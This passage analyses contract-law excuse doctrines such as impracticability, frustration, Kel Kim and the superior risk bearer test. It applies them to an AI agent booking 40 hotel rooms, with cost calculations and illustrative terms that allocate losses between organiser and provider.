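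Eisenberg has proposed a test based on the parties' shared assumptions rather than a comparison of their costs. As Johnston describes it, a court would excuse a promisor if both parties had tacitly assumed that an event would not happen. They might have assumed that no event would cause the promisor a loss much greater than the risk they reasonably expected it to take on. If a travel company promised rooms at $300 and has to pay $420, a judge would ask whether a 40% increase was far beyond what the parties had in mind. That question is also hard to answer, and the parties may never have thought about it. Victor Goldberg, whom Johnston cites, argues that Eisenberg's test neither explains nor justifies the results of the leading cases, and Johnston says the same of Posner and Rosenfield's test.

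Other critics doubt that there is a gap in the contract for a court to fill. In a 1992 article, George Triantis argued against the doctrine of impracticability. He reasoned that parties can use a contract to allocate risks they do not know about, without imagining each event. A company that promises rooms at $300 takes the risk of a higher market price, whether the cause is a festival, a flood in another hotel or something nobody has thought of. *Carbon County* fits this view, since Posner treated government intervention as one of the many things that can change a price.

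Wagner replies that real contracts do not allocate all unknown risks efficiently, so excuse is still needed. Triantis's argument also seems stronger for prices than for purposes. The price of Henry's flat showed who would gain or lose if rents changed, but it showed less clearly who would bear the loss if there was no procession. The argument is weaker still for the organiser and the provider. An instruction to book at $300 limits what the agent may spend, but the provider has not promised that rooms will cost $300.

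Another problem, according to Camero, is that the test depends on who could have insured more cheaply, not on who did insure. A party may have skipped insurance because it wrongly assumed that the other side was the cheaper insurer, or because it knew that the other side had already bought a policy. Courts have a good reason to ignore who actually insured, because excusing parties who fail to insure would discourage them from buying insurance. But the incentive to insure works only if the parties can predict how a court would compare them, which brings back the problem of uncertainty.

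### A rule of no excuse

Johnston thinks courts should enforce promises unless the contract itself says when they end. He argues that a contract protects the parties from later market prices and also assures them that someone will be willing to trade on the agreed day. This lets people invest with more confidence. For example, an organiser who knows that 40 rooms are secure at $300 can pay for speakers' flights and print the programme.

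A contract also creates a risk that the other party will fail to perform for reasons of its own. Damages deal with that risk by giving each side a reason to control its own costs. If courts excuse many promises, each side has less protection against that risk and less reason to control its costs.

Johnston also argues that parties can easily change a rule of no excuse. A party who wants to be excused if there is a flood can ask for a force majeure clause and pay for it through the price. The other side also learns from the request not to rely too heavily on performance. If courts excused promises whenever they thought reasonable parties would have wanted an excuse, he argues, no wording would be clear enough to stop the courts from doing so.

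That last claim seems too strong as a criticism of the superior risk bearer test. The test is a default rule, and in *Carbon County* Posner refused to consider excuse once he had found that the contract assigned the risk. The parties may still be unsure whether a judge will find their wording clear enough, but that is a smaller problem.

New York's law comes close to Johnston's rule. This matters because about half the contracts that chose a governing law in one large sample of company filings chose New York's. In the leading case, *Kel Kim Corp. v. Central Markets* (1987), a company had leased an empty supermarket to use as a roller-skating rink and promised to carry at least $1 million of liability insurance. Insurers then cut back cover during a crisis in the insurance market, and the company could not get a policy for more than $500,000. New York's highest court refused to excuse it.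 Norton Rose Fulbright's *Defenses of impossibility of performance and frustration of purpose* quotes the court's explanation that the company could have foreseen the problem and "guarded against" it in the lease.

Johnston found 195 later New York cases that cited or discussed *Kel Kim*. Only one excused a party for impossibility, because performance would have violated a court order in a family dispute. He found no New York case since 1987 that excused anyone for frustration. These figures may exaggerate how strict the rule is in practice, because the parties may settle without going to court if the case is obvious, such as when a hall has burned down.

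The strict rule and the superior risk bearer test will often give the same result. The rink could do more than its landlord to prevent skating accidents, so the test would probably have favoured the landlord too. In another New York case, a court refused to excuse a promoter whose boxer had failed a drug test before a fight. The boxer had failed such tests before, and the promoter was surely better placed than the other side to reduce the risk of another failure.

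The case-by-case test and the fixed rule give different results for a farmer whose crop dies of blight. Under a strict version of Johnston's rule, the farmer owes damages unless the contract limits the promise to that crop or excuses the farmer for blight. Large grain traders can be expected to know such a rule, but a small farmer may learn of it only after the harvest fails.

Camero reports that Karl Llewellyn, the lead drafter of the American statute on sales, drew a different conclusion from force majeure clauses. He thought they were so common that most businesses must expect to be excused when an event makes performance impracticable, so the law should excuse them even without a clause. But the clauses could also be common because firms don't expect a court to excuse them without one.

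Wagner defends excuse against critics who go at least as far as Johnston. One of them, Michelle White, argued in 1988 that courts should never discharge a contract. Wagner concludes that excuse gives appropriate incentives to promisees as well as promisors. Eric Posner's example of a buyer who adapts a factory for the contracted goods helps show why the promisee's incentives matter.

| Buyer invests | Value of the goods | Net value if delivery is certain | Average net value if the chance is 50% |
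|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 5 | 120 | 115 | 55 |
| 10 | 128 | 118 | 54 |

If the chance of delivery is 50%, the buyer should invest 5. But a buyer who will receive full damages whenever the goods fail to arrive can treat delivery as certain and will invest 10. If the court excuses the seller instead, the buyer bears the loss and has a reason to invest 5. Sellers still have a reason to take precautions if the court excuses them only for events they could not reasonably have prevented.

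But the gain in this example is only 1, and Johnston could say that the buyer should learn about the risk from a contract clause. His argument seems persuasive for firms that negotiate their terms. Wagner's defence is more useful where one side had no realistic chance to ask for a clause.

### A court afterwards and an agent at 2 a.m.

The effect of a no-excuse rule on an AI agent's provider and user would depend on what each promised. A provider that guaranteed a price would have to honor it, but one that promised only a competent agent would pay only for careless mistakes. The superior risk bearer test led to much the same results in the hotel example, but the fixed rule doesn't require anyone to compare the parties' ability to insure.

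The main weakness of the fixed rule is that Johnston's argument assumes a party can bargain for a different one. A customer who pays $20 a month for an agent can't negotiate a force majeure clause with the provider. If the provider's standard terms put every loss on the customer, the customer will bear those losses even when the provider could bear them more cheaply.

An agent also has to act without the evidence a court would have. A judge can order the organiser to produce bank statements and insurance policies, and the provider to say how many bookings it handles. At 2 a.m. the agent has only an instruction and a short notice about a flood, so it couldn't work out who the superior risk bearer was. It shouldn't need to, because if booking would probably waste the organiser's money, that is true whichever party eventually pays.

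The agent needs to know beforehand what to do, and the parties need to know who will pay. A court that judges case by case can decide only who pays, and only after the loss.

An AI agent makes written terms much easier to get in one respect. Firms often leave gaps in their contracts because lawyers are expensive, but an agent can ask the customer a question at almost no expense, so the main burden is the time the customer spends answering.

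Suppose that on one night in 200, news about the venue leaves a 40% chance that the organiser will cancel. Without further instructions, the agent's cheapest choice is to phone the organiser and wait if nobody can give an answer. By the earlier figures, this costs $1,540 on average. Suppose instead that the agent had asked in the evening whether it could book refundable rooms at $340 if the conference came into doubt, and the organiser had agreed. The agent could then book those rooms if the call failed. They cost $1,600 more if the conference goes ahead, which has a 60% chance, so they add $960 on average. Since the call fails half the time, the total would be $100 for the call plus half of $960, or $580.

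The evening question therefore saves $960 on the bad night, or an average of $4.80 a booking. If the organiser takes half a minute to answer and their time is worth $60 an hour, the question costs 50 cents. A similar question about an event a tenth as likely would save an average of only 48 cents, so the agent should not ask it.

*Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025) discusses a theoretical model by the economists Corrao, Flynn and Sastry that supports this conclusion. The model separates the cost of writing precise terms from the cost of proving a breach later. In this model, even tiny writing costs make it optimal to leave contracts vague. Adding an eleventh level of performance to a contract that already has ten requires distinguishing it from the others, but improves decisions only in a narrow range of cases. Rinehart expects AI to make precise terms cheaper to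 write, which in theory should make contracts more complete, but the model implies that some gaps will remain as long as writing costs anything.

Rinehart also doubts that activity logs and a model's explanations of its own behaviour would meet legal standards of proof. He warns that every American state restricts who may draft legal documents or give legal advice, so an AI agent that negotiates a contract with a supplier might break the law. An agent that only records its customer's choices seems less likely to do so. One that explained to the organiser what a clause meant might be taking more of a risk, because courts have ruled against LegalZoom, a company that sells legal documents online, for answering specific questions about contract terms.

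If an agent can easily ask the customer questions, a court could also interpret gaps in the terms differently. A customer's silence about a foreseeable risk, such as the venue closing, is better evidence that they accepted it when the agent asked what to do and the customer chose to skip the question. It would still be weak evidence if the customer had to click through 30 such questions, since hardly anyone would read them.

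The provider also decides which questions to ask and which answer to suggest, and it has a reason to suggest the one that leaves the customer with the loss. The superior risk bearer test may be most useful here. A provider that handles thousands of hotel bookings can compare the costs once for each common event and offer the cheaper allocation as the standard choice. A regulator or court could use the same comparison to check whether that choice was reasonable. Posner and Rosenfield did not propose this use of the test, which is an inference from their theory.

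### Sample terms for the forty rooms

The terms below are illustrative drafts for the hotel example and do not come from any provider's contract. The instruction is still to book 40 rooms tonight at $300 each.

| Event | What the agent does | Spending limit | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before payment, the venue announces that it cannot host the conference | Phones the organiser and, if nobody answers by 5:30 a.m., books refundable rooms | $340 a room | Organiser |
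| The price rises above $300 before payment | Books up to the limit and asks before paying more | $330 a room | Organiser |
| The agent pays after the venue's website has announced that it cannot host the conference | Tells the organiser at once and asks the hotel to cancel | No further spending | Provider, up to $12,000 |
| The venue closes after a sensible booking | Tells the organiser and changes nothing | No further spending | Organiser, who buys event cancellation cover |
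| Anything else puts the conference in doubt before payment | Phones the organiser and, if nobody answers by 5:30 a.m., follows the original instruction | $300 a room | Organiser |

The term about the venue's announcement would not apply on the night of the flood if the venue announced only that the building had flooded. NIPSCO's force majeure clause did not apply for a similar reason. It covered government orders that "wholly or partly prevent" the use of the coal, but the regulators had only made its use unprofitable. The organiser could extend the term to any flood at the venue, but then an inch of water in the basement could lead the agent to spend an extra $1,600 on refundable rooms.

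If the notice is too vague for that term, the agent has to use the term for anything else. If the organiser doesn't answer the phone, the agent pays for non-refundable rooms. At a 40% chance of cancellation, this has an expected cost of $4,800, the worst result available. The draft would be better if it required the agent to book refundable rooms in this case too. A general phrase such as "anything else" is also risky in court. The lease in *Kel Kim* listed events such as riots, strikes and bad weather, followed by "other similar causes", and the court read those words narrowly. A judge might similarly decide that a term written mainly about the venue did not cover an airline strike.

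The $330 limit protects the organiser from a small price rise but not from a long wait. If the price jumps to $420 at 6 a.m. and the organiser sleeps until 8 a.m., the agent will wait, and the price may rise further. The limit also conflicts with the permission to pay $340 for refundable rooms. Each term makes sense alone, but an agent given both must be told which one applies.

The provider's promise to pay depends on proving what the website showed and when. The provider could save a dated copy of the page just before each payment and agree to pay if it has no copy. Even then, this term would give it no reason to check anywhere else, so the organiser would get nothing if the venue had announced the closure only by email.

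The term about a closure after a sensible booking works only if the organiser remembers to buy the insurance and the policy covers the cause of the closure. The agent could help by asking for the policy number before it books. If the organiser has no policy, they at least learn that evening that the $12,000 is at risk.

The hotel has not agreed to these terms. If the agent exceeds the limit and pays $420 a room, the hotel can probably keep the money, because the organiser gave the agent the means to pay and the hotel didn't know about the limit. A human assistant would have to repay the excess, but the software can't, so the terms should require the provider to refund whatever the agent spends above the limit. Here the refund would be $90 a room, or $3,600.
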